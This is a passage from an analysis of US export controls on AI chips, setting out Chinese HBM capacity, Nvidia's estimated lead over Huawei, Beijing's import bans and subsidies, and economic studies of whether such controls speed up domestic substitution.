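CXMT is expanding quickly. It was expected to raise the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. To find out what this would achieve, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM into two parts:

Lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

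Nvidia's advantage in memory falls from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in calculation per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. The product is an overall advantage of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. If this is right, controls on HBM will gradually matter less, and controls on the machines SMIC needs to increase its transistor density will matter more.

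Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Under an optimistic forecast of Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H200-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

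Twelve to 18 million H200-equivalents would still be between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's total output in 2026. By 2030 China could therefore have enough domestic chips to do much of what American companies do with AI today, even if those companies could do far more by then.

### Beijing's purchasing rules and subsidies

China's government has responded to the shortage by restricting imports as well as paying for domestic production. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for China, the Financial Times reported. According to press reports that November, the government also banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on projects further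 along case by case.

The Financial Times reported that the provincial governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were also cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output. A data centre with the full discount would pay 25 to 35 percent less for power than if it had used H20s. Patel and colleagues report that the state also invests directly in suppliers, including about $2 billion in CXMT from its third national chip fund.

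China refused the H20, and in 2026 Beijing kept out most of the much faster H200s too. This counts against McGuire's view in December 2025 that the H20 refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Beijing has apparently been willing to leave its AI companies short of computing power so that Chinese chipmakers have customers.

Those chipmakers now have most of the market. Huawei's Eric Xu said this autumn that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is plausible, since Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest reported quarter. Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can get it, according to Epoch AI, but the American and Chinese governments have both restricted access to its chips. Huawei is also looking for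 customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but exports leave fewer chips for China.

### What the shortage has and hasn't prevented

Chinese companies' best models are still only months behind the best that American companies have released, although the American companies may have stronger models that they use only internally.

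Chinese companies have relied heavily on American chips, so a lag of a few months is not good evidence that Chinese chips can replace them. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues reported that year that DeepSeek's models also produced most of their text on Western hardware. Chinese companies had about a million Nvidia H20s, could legally rent faster chips abroad, and learned from American models through distillation.

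The shortage has had more effect on how widely Chinese companies can offer AI. By McGuire's figures, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones in December 2025. He also found no evidence of a large AI cluster abroad that a Chinese company both owned and ran. He attributes the low investment mainly to a lack of chips, but Chinese companies also earn less from cloud services, so they might have spent less even with enough chips.

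The next year will be a better test of Chinese hardware, because BIS's November rule restricts renting chips abroad and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s. If leading Chinese models are still only a few months behind American ones at the end of 2027, then either computing power matters less to their quality than supporters of the controls believe, or Huawei's chips have become good enough to train them. A lag of a year or more would suggest that earlier access to Nvidia chips had hidden the effect of the controls.

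### Have the controls sped up substitution?

Critics say the controls have made China replace American technology sooner. Economists can't observe a China without controls, so they compare companies that a restriction affected with similar companies it didn't affect.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule on goods with possible military uses in China. BIS had proposed covering 77 product categories, then dropped 18. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with those that had imported only the dropped ones, up to 2013. Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 90 percent relative to the comparison group. Research spending rose by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent.

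Chinese suppliers of the controlled products applied for more than four times as many related patents as before, but this was an increase of only 0.07 patents per company each year, from a very low base of about 0.02.

The comparison is good but not perfect. BIS chose the dropped products partly because they were less useful to the military or easier to buy elsewhere, so their importers may have differed in other ways. When the researchers matched companies more closely by size, growth and past research, patents still rose, but the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant. Sales at the affected companies fell by about 3 percent. The study is fairly strong evidence that controls increased effort, but it leaves open whether that effort led to lasting technological improvement.

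World Bank economists found almost the opposite for companies on the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese companies on the list with others in the same sector with similar patent histories. The companies on the list applied for 9.9 percent fewer patents, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for how often other patents cited them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

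The two results can both be right, because the 2007 rule took away products that companies could try to replace, while a listing also cut companies off from research partners. In both studies, patenting rose upstream in the supply chain, among suppliers of controlled products after 2007 and in the technologies that listed companies' fields drew on. CXMT and Chinese toolmakers are in a similar position today, because Huawei can no longer simply buy the best foreign memory.

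Patents are an imperfect measure of this effort, because a company that loses its market in a country may stop filing there even if it invents as much as before. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields, compared with other fields. It suggests that Chinese companies also filed less abroad because they expected to sell less in the United States.

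There is less evidence about where Chinese companies buy instead. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes studies in which they turned to non-American suppliers of similar technology. After 2007 these suppliers filled only part of the gap, since total imports of the controlled products still fell by 55 percent. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere, estimate that more recent export controls reduced the market value of American suppliers by $130 billion. Chinese buyers have few foreign alternatives for advanced AI chips because the foreign direct product rule covers nearly all of them.

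These studies cover earlier restrictions and many kinds of company, so they can't show how the AI chip controls affected Huawei. Its spending on tools is clear evidence that it is trying harder, but the results vary by product. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). Phone chips don't need HBM, and SMIC's low yields matter less for them because their dies are small. But Huawei had to make its 2026 AI chip slower than the previous model.

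### Would Beijing have done it anyway?

The usual reply to the critics is that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up its first state chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for much greater self-sufficiency. Patel and colleagues compare the policy with China's exclusion of Google, which helped domestic internet companies grow.

That long-standing aim explains how the government has behaved better than how companies have. Huawei had TSMC make its Ascend 910A until Washington cut off its access in 2020. Large Chinese internet companies bought Nvidia chips for as long as they could. Without the controls, Beijing would probably still have paid for Chinese factories, but Huawei would have had little reason to use SMIC for its best chips, and AI companies would have had little reason to put up with CANN.

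The history of CXMT's HBM3E could support either side. The company began work on it as early as 2024, and the United States did not restrict HBM until that December. But newspapers had been reporting for months that the restriction was coming, so CXMT may have started because it expected one.

The controls have also held back China's chip industry, even as they encouraged it. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000, if it had enough HBM for all its dies. That exaggerates the effect of the controls, because without them many customers would have bought from Nvidia. Still, it suggests that Huawei has lost far more output to restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines than it has so far gained from extra effort.

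Whether US controls speed up or slow down China's replacement of American chips therefore depends on which goods they cover. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can sell them. Strict limits on Nvidia combined with loose limits on chipmaking machines would help Huawei most. Washington came closest to the opposite policy when it allowed H200 sales and kept the other controls, but Beijing then protected Huawei's market.
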